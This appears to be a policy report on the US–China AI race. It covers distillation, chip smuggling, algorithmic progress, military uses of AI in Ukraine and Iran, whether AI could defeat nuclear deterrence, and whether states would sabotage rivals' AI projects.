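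The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for the accusations. This makes some sense, because Anthropic's public models refuse many hacking requests, so a copier would learn little about hacking from their answers. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports, from one anonymous source, that Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation. If this is right, Z.ai was relying on American models to a significant extent.

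Smuggled chips help followers with the computing power they cannot buy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two separate estimates and combined them:

- **Diversion:** Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of this. Epoch adjusted for false allegations, for chips that never arrived and for smuggling that nobody detected, and got a median of 530,000.
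- **Resale:** Reporters have counted sellers in China's grey market and asked how many chips they handle. Multiplying the two and allowing for sales outside this market gives a median of 700,000.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Before the other adjustments, the alleged cases would imply about 350,000 H100-equivalents if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had found only 10%. On the median estimate, smuggling made China's stock of compute about 50% larger than it would otherwise have been. World capacity takes a little over five months to grow by the same proportion.

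Espionage could close the gap much faster. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about three terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese companies. No government is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model. A government that did would catch up at once, but it would still need chips to run the model, and it would fall behind again unless it also learned how to build the next one.

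Open-weight models help other countries catch up more than they help China. The strongest ones are mostly Chinese, so China has few American open models better than its own to download, though Chinese companies can learn from each other's models. Open weights shorten the gap for Russia or a European start-up from years to months, without any espionage.

### Why less compute has meant a lag of only months

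China is about two years behind the United States in AI compute, yet its models are only about seven months behind.

Better algorithms explain much of this. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability to about a sixth each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

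Algorithms improve about sixfold a year and hardware grows 2.5-fold, so each country's effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If both countries get the better algorithms at the same time, a country whose rival has 6.5 times as much compute stays about eight months behind. This calculation treats each country as a single developer, but its result is close to the measured average.

It also shows how the lag might grow. If strict export controls raised the American advantage to 12 times, as Rhodium Group projected for 2027, the lag would rise to about 11 months. If American companies kept their best ideas secret, so that Chinese algorithms improved threefold a year and American ones sixfold, the lag would grow by about three months every year, so secrecy could matter more than chips over several years.

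Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. The November rule on renting chips abroad may soon show how much compute matters. According to The Business Times, Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. But using more compute on a single model does not guarantee a lead. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for American models, Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 4 with over 100 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Chinese model came out four months later and scored less than two points lower on an index where GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are eight points apart.

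### Models the public cannot use

These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's employees had a version of Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic announced it and 15 weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of similar ability. If a Chinese company releases its models as soon as they are ready, its true lag behind Anthropic is longer than the measured lag, perhaps by two or three months.

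The gap between companies' internal and public models may be growing. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Holding a model back prevents rivals from distilling it. A company that used such a model only for its own research could pull ahead without any change in the public rankings, and Chinese models might even seem to be catching up.

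### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The strongest reason to expect a lead to grow is that better models may help build their successors. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap may already be widening for this reason.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up from AI in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International's *Google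 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Amodei's view that AI is already speeding up its own progress has some experimental support. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, it needed less than half as much compute. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

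These findings can all be true. If writing code takes a third of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, research becomes only 1.5 times as fast, or less if the researcher spends the saved time waiting for chips. Choosing better experiments could help much more, because it saves compute, which labs are short of. DeepMind's steady trend is good evidence that automated coding had not transformed its research by October. It is weaker evidence about models that choose experiments well, because those models are only months old. Amodei and Kavukcuoglu know more about their labs than outsiders do, but neither has published a measurement that separates AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff.

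Faster research would also have to help the leader more than its followers. Chinese companies can use their own models for research, and sometimes American ones. But if the *TasteVal* trend continued and Chinese models were six months behind, American models would be four times as efficient at choosing experiments, and American companies would also have more chips to run them on.

The trends on Epoch's index don't clearly show whether the American lead is growing. scaling01 finds that by July Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year and Z.ai's 16, which would widen the gap between them by nine points a year. But Anthropic's rate falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's was 14, slower than Z.ai's. If runaway acceleration in AI research had already begun, it should be visible at more than one American company.

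### What would show that a lead is lasting?

The usual measure of a lead is how long ago the leader had the capabilities that the follower has now. If the leader suddenly speeds up, this figure hardly changes at first, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. A forward-looking measure, the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, would show a growing lead sooner, but it requires a forecast.

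scaling01 has made one that the next few months will test. If past trends continue, the best Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The 90% range runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Mythos Preview's own score is an estimate, so Fable 5, which scored about the same and has an official score, might be a better target. If no Chinese model has reached that level by the end of June 2027, the lead is probably growing.

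One late model could be bad luck, so a convincing result would need several releases in a row from more than one company, all measured with the same private tests. Independent evaluators working inside the American companies could record when each internal model was ready, which would remove the distortion from delayed releases. Tracking how much compute each country's developers need to reach a fixed score would also help. If the Chinese figure stopped falling while the American one continued to fall, ideas would no longer be spreading, and the American lead could grow from months to years.

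## Does better AI become military power, and can it defeat nuclear deterrence?

A lead of several months in AI changes the balance of power only if it helps the leading state win wars or intimidate others. In Ukraine and Iran, AI has made armed forces faster and some weapons much more accurate. But the AI that has helped Ukraine most is small and cheap, and the United States has not defeated Iran despite having the best models. Even a much larger lead would probably not make it safe to invade a state with well-hidden nuclear weapons.

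### Drones in Ukraine

Most of Ukraine's attack drones carry a camera and explosives, and a pilot steers them by radio. Russian jamming often breaks the connection before the drone arrives. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and flies the rest of the way. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that one company mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100.

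*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, gives the best-known estimate of the effect. It found that AI navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew would need fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, instead of nearly seven. Bondar also describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but that fits only the cautious end of the ranges, because a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and they count a drone that lands within a "reasonable radius" as a success. The improvement is probably large, but its exact size is uncertain.

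AI guidance was rare at first. In 2024, when Ukraine was building nearly two million drones a year, it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the army wanted AI in half of the drones it bought in 2025, and predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". A twelve-fold increase would also have required far more drones, because a fleet hits only 2.5 times as many targets if half of it becomes four times as accurate. AI guidance did spread quickly, though. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for mid-range ones. Rozouvan (2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 loitering munitions of a single AI-guided type, the Hornet, in three months. The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres.

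AI's contribution to the war as a whole is much harder to measure. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones account for over 95% of strikes, but that figure includes drones steered by hand (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine also makes far more drones than it did. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026) cites President Zelensky's forecast of ten million in 2026, about five times the number in 2024, so quantity may have mattered as much as accuracy. Ferguson credits Ukrainian companies that revise their products within weeks of hearing from soldiers, and blames Russian corruption and incompetence. Both armies can also get around jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable and need neither radio nor AI.

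Ukraine's attack drones, like Russia's, need only small models and cheap chips, not a frontier model. Data from real combat are harder to get, and Ukraine uses them to attract partners. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) quotes Fedorov as saying that partners can train their models on the war's data while Ukraine gets new weapons sooner. Battlefield advantages also tend to be short-lived. According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware in weeks, though encryption protects the software for longer. Russia does not always encrypt its drones' software. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July carried readable object-recognition code.

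### Language models in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officers chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Its image-recognition software marks possible targets, and the system suggests which aircraft or missile could strike each one. Officers used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

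Anthropic's Claude let commanders question the system in ordinary language. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that they could ask, for example, for a list of missile batteries in order of importance. After a strike, the system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Officials describe very large gains in speed. One official cited by CSIS said that image recognition made targeting ten times as fast and that language models sped it up a further five times. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites a general who said that AI cut the time for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. That could easily save an aircraft, but producing target lists faster helps only if there are weapons to use and the targets are worth hitting.

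American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. AI was only part of the reason, because planners were working from a long-standing target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The pace then slowed, probably because commanders were saving missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. It picked up once Iran's air defences were weak enough for planes to use cheaper weapons. Over 38 days the United States hit about 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's rate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, the army fired its entire stock of one new missile, and replenishing American stockpiles will take years.

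The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the campaign against Iran achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. By July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nine months after the first strikes, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American intelligence officials estimated in the spring that up to half of Iran's drones might have survived, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026). Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War* notes that Iran disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz without naval superiority, because mines, missiles and drones made the passage too risky.

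Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. Ferguson, by contrast, thinks the United States lost because its weapons were obsolete, and that tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day could have destroyed most of Iran's forces and perhaps kept the strait open. He may be right about the strait, but his plan depends mostly on drone factories, which the United States did not have. Destroying more targets also might not have made Iran's government give in.

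It is also unclear whether faster targeting was more accurate. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians according to O'Connor and over 170 people according to Klare. The site had once been part of a military base, and nobody had updated the American maps. Officials first blamed human error, and later press reports also blamed over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm there increased, but President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in 2017, so AI is not the only possible cause.

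### Cyber operations

How fast defenders fix the flaws that AI finds largely determines whether better models help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. Firefox's developers fixed theirs quickly with Claude Mythos Preview, but many organisations are slow to install fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. The American government blamed North Korea, which had apparently used a leaked American tool.

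Cheap models could make such attacks more common, because the best open models have recently been only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw and the software's developer issues a fix at once. A bank that installs the fix within a month would be protected before an open model could find the flaw, but a hospital that takes nine months would be exposed for two to five months.

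Cheap models seem to narrow the gap between weak and strong attackers more against ordinary organisations than against well-protected software, where weak attackers still lag far behind. In the official tests, Kimi K3 exploited none of the browser flaws but completed one in ten attacks on a simulated company network. At that rate, a criminal group that tried ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, though real networks may have defenders who notice.

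Hacking has rarely decided a war. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers cut off thousands of satellite modems, but the Ukrainian army found other connections and kept fighting. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a cyberattack on a nuclear state's communications would also cause only temporary disruption, so the attacker would have to follow up with force. He thinks cyber operations might discourage war slightly, because a government that suspects intruders in its systems cannot be sure that a complicated attack will work. It would be more dangerous if one state could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's, because that state could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

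### Weapons in the hands of small groups

Fearon worries more about terrorists and other small groups than about a great power with a decisive new weapon. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, somebody would try. Even if only one person in 100 million wanted to, that would be 80 of the world's eight billion people.

Knowing how to make a weapon is not enough. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and a lot of money, tried biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks failed, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, far fewer than it could have. Fearon notes that large-scale production and delivery are difficult and easier for the authorities to detect. A pathogen that spreads by itself would avoid much of this difficulty, but a 2025 review he cites found experts divided on whether anyone could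 design one effectively.

States are somewhat less likely to use biological weapons, because they fear retaliation and might infect their own people. The United States and China therefore share an interest in keeping these weapons from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Policing biological research would be harder than policing nuclear technology, since the same research also produces medicines.

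Fearon also expects AI to help small groups spread propaganda. He doubts that it could make most people believe the same thing, and thinks it is more likely to increase distrust, which would make it harder for governments to respond to any of these threats.

### Why nuclear deterrence would probably survive

Fearon, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it still cannot safely invade. For the same reason, Fearon argues, a state that became immensely rich through AI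 could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed one.

AI would defeat nuclear deterrence only if it let a state destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with superintelligence.

A disarming attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and destroy them all at about the same time. Suppose the defender has 100 weapons in separate places, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one does not depend on the others:

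| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon would probably still leave at least one that could destroy a city. The attacker also could not know which row of the table applied. AI might improve simulations of the attack, but nobody can test them against a real one. Treating each weapon's survival as independent may make the attack look harder than it is, because a new way of tracking submarines could expose all of them at once. That risk is a good reason for a state to keep several kinds of nuclear weapon.

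The defender can make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys and toss a coin to decide where to move its launchers, so no AI could predict where they will go. It can also disconnect its command systems from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with printed code tables.

Edward Geist makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon cites. To find every weapon, an attacker would have to combine reports from many kinds of sensor into one reliable picture. Geist argues that this problem may be too complex for any computer to solve, particularly if the defender uses AI to create false signals. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, such as planning the best delivery routes, but an approximate answer is not good enough here if a single missed submarine can destroy several cities.

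Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably or travel with decoys, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver bombs by sea or smuggle them in. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defences. In 2025 Ukraine showed that weapons can be smuggled into a large, well-guarded country when it attacked Russian airfields with drones it had hidden deep inside Russia.

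Nuclear weapons don't prevent every conflict. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. AI might therefore help a country take a disputed border region from a nuclear-armed rival, but not the rival's capital, which the rival would accept far more risk to keep.

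### How Fearon could be wrong

Superintelligence might do things that humans cannot foresee. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. If AI could do anything, no policy could protect against it, and nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but a government cannot use it to judge how likely a disarming strike is or whether racing would help.

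A more specific worry is that AI will make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. An hour after it was last detected, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. After a day, that area grows to about 180,000 square kilometres, so more frequent detection would greatly help an attacker. Britain would be especially vulnerable because it normally has only one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol.

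Fearon replies that defenders would adapt. If missile submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could even move them into large lakes. But adapting would take years, and better software for analysing sonar could arrive much sooner. The attacker would face delays too, because even the best software needs enough sensors in the right parts of the ocean. Fearon's argument is more convincing about the long run than about the first few years after a breakthrough.

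The belief that a disarming strike is possible could be dangerous even if it is false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis. Fearon considers a planned surprise attack unlikely, but worries that in a crisis each side might fear the other was about to strike. Some precautions would add to the danger, such as programming missiles so that nobody could redirect them after launch.

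### Countries without nuclear weapons

Fearon's argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. AI could help an attacker take their territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground, where sensors can find them and accurate weapons can hit them. The war in Ukraine supports this. But whoever uses a new capability first may gain a lot before others adapt. Fearon's example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

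Germany has renounced nuclear weapons by treaty and relies mainly on the United States to deter a nuclear attack. In Fearon's auction, an American president would have to risk American cities to protect German ones, and a threat to do that is less believable than a threat to defend one's own country. Friedrich Merz called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection shortly before he became chancellor in 2025. Better AI would not give Germany the deterrent that a nuclear arsenal gives North Korea. If AI made conventional attacks more likely to succeed, more governments might want their own nuclear weapons.

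Russia is the country most likely to threaten Germany. It is far behind in frontier AI, but it has long experience of drone warfare, where the AI that matters most is cheap. Ferguson counts Western Europe among the losers of the drone age because it makes few drones and, apart from Britain, has little recent experience of war. He thinks Western Europe's best asset is Ukraine. German companies already make attack drones for the Ukrainian army, so Germany could improve its defences considerably without building a frontier model, by producing many more of these drones and learning from the soldiers who use them.

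## Would a state that is falling behind attack, or make an agreement?

A state that expects a rival to build superintelligence first could try to wreck the rival's project, or it could negotiate limits for both countries. If the United States or China came to fear domination by the other, covert sabotage would be quite likely. An open military attack would be much less likely, because both have nuclear weapons. The two countries have not agreed to limit how capable their AI may become, and they have no reliable way yet to check whether the other is complying with such a limit.

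### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that if a rival were building a superintelligence that could dominate a great power, that power would disable the project before it was finished. They add that if every government knows this, none will try to build one. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence mainly to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans. A worried rival would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It could then move to overt cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to missiles. To make the threat of such attacks less dangerous, the paper recommends that governments discuss in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from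 cities and accept inspections.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But sabotage would deprive a government racing to superintelligence only of its project, whereas a government that started a nuclear war would lose its cities. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, the project costs 20, and staying out is worth nothing. If the rival's sabotage works with probability *s*, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 20 on average, so the country gains by racing unless the rival can stop the project at least 80% of the time. If successful sabotage also did damage worth 100, a 40% chance of success would be enough to remove that gain.

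Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND made essentially this objection, arguing that a country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that sabotage is useful even against a rival determined to race. They argue that the rival has to spend money on protection and has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and that its reaction to mild sabotage reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it implies that the threat of sabotage might not prevent one.

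### Seeing the bid in time

Sabotage has to come after a rival's bid becomes visible and before it succeeds. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that MAIM only works if progress is moderately fast. If progress is too fast, China won't notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get a lead worth sabotaging.

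The warning signs may also be unclear. Even Google DeepMind's own statements in autumn 2026 differed on how much AI was speeding up its research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement from outside the company, about models it had not released.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would provoke retaliation. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national power cut, whereas a company can automate its research gradually. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information is dangerous, but blame the race itself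 and say their proposals would reduce the danger.

### Stopping a project without starting a war

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to sabotage because its data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most labs have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Mazarr replies that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They have different tasks in mind. Disabling one company's training run is much easier than stopping a national industry, but the company's competitors could carry on.

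Destroying computers might not delay a rival for long either. At the current rate of growth, chip factories make as much AI capacity in nine months as already exists. If an attack destroyed half of America's AI chips, factories could replace them in about five months, provided production continued and there were buildings and power for the new chips. China could cause a longer delay by cutting off Taiwan's factories, which are much closer to its forces than American data centres are, but that would probably start the war that sabotage is supposed to avoid.

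Covert sabotage carries less risk of war than an open attack, but it is a poor way to warn a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible, and also that early attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line. An attack works as a warning only if the victim recognises it as one and knows roughly who it came from. A company whose training run failed might think its own engineers had made a mistake.

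Delaney gives rough probabilities for the whole argument, with China as the saboteur:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If it did, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. The same estimates give a 17% chance of the dangerous case, in which China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. They are one analyst's guesses, and raising each by ten percentage points would change the 25% to 39%, while lowering each by ten would change it to 15%.

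Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it cannot compete in AI any other way. China can hope to copy American advances within months. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

States at war have already attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region. It cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military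 attack on a cloud provider of this size.

Iran was probably not trying to slow American AI. RUSI suggests that it wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and perhaps find out whether the sites supported enemy forces. Iran is highly unlikely to have known whether they did. Vincent Boulanin, an expert quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare* (2026), thought the sites were very likely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. But Amazon also hosts the American military's Maven system. A data centre that does military work can be a lawful target if the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Few attackers could find out what a particular building was running.

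The Iranian strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja on one point: cheap drones can put a very expensive data centre out of action. They are weaker evidence about escalation, since Iran was already at war with the United States and the buildings were in countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's strikes on Sber and Yandex in October are a harder test, because Russia is a nuclear power. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but it and Ukraine were already at war. Neither case shows how Washington would react if China bombed a data centre in Texas in peacetime.

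### What governments did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Governments have considered attacking rivals' nuclear programmes more often than they have done it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and some prominent people, including for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the American government to threaten the Soviet Union with war. President Truman instead proposed international control of nuclear energy in 1946. The talks failed because the Americans wanted controls in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first.

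An American attack on the Soviet Union would have been difficult anyway. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and an American military study in 1949 concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The American government also thought it had more time. In July 1949 its intelligence agencies considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one that August. A superintelligence might be more useful for disarming a rival than 50 bombs were, so it would be more dangerous to wait, or to misjudge when a rival will have one.

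In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites. In 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about preventing a Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Officials feared a wider war and could not be sure of finding every facility. Some also thought a small Chinese arsenal would change little. Chinese leaders would not have that last reason for restraint if they expected American superintelligence to change everything.

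Threats have sometimes led to talks. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, Soviet officials hinted that they might strike China's nuclear sites. Beijing soon agreed to negotiate, but it kept its nuclear weapons.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. In Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years, but inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel were bombing Iran again eight months later.

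Bombing a data centre would set AI back less than bombing a reactor would set back a nuclear programme, because a company can keep copies of its model in several countries and its engineers would still know how to train the next one. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a superintelligence or serving a chatbot.

The most important difference is that the state with most reason to attack over AI would be the one falling behind, and its target would probably be a nuclear power, whereas Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons and were attacked by stronger states. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a closer match, because the weaker state attacked the stronger one. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites it as a case of strategic desperation and thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the race to AGI might plausibly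 feel similarly desperate.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller groups the ways to discourage an attack on AI development under three headings: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

A country can make an attack less likely to succeed by guarding its data centres, hiding some of them, spreading its work across more sites and preparing to rebuild. It could also attack the enemy's weapons first, but that would risk war. Protection is expensive and slows AI development, and an attacker can still look for unprotected targets.

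Threats of retaliation are cheaper but harder to believe, especially when an attack would be small and impossible to trace. Threatening only the attacker's AI may not deter a country that is behind, because it has less to lose. The United States, for example, has six or seven times as much AI computing power to lose as China.

Reassurance, perhaps through joint research or openness about what a country is building, makes peace more attractive to the other side. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He admits that companies raising money have strong reasons to exaggerate.

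These methods can conflict. MAIM works only if each country's AI remains vulnerable, and Delaney notes that someone who wants it to work might advise American labs against adopting the very best cybersecurity. That seems a bad trade, because security weak enough to let in Chinese saboteurs would also let in thieves. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend making American AI resilient and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Mazarr recommends something similar, along with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI.

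Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no country could win total victory at a single moment. In that case, few governments would have reason to attack. If he is wrong, resilience would still protect a country against sabotage, but perhaps not against a rival's superintelligence.

### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has used an exercise to test how Americans might respond to a Chinese bid for AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs, in which participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers. They learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company said its system had already crossed a threshold the company considered AGI, and asked for government support.

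Participants first had to decide whether to believe either claim. The $200 billion is less than a third of what four American technology companies are investing in 2026, and China would struggle to buy enough chips with it. Participants often recommended more capital investment and looser energy rules for American AI, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or classified data.

Their choices beyond that depended on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China favoured speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

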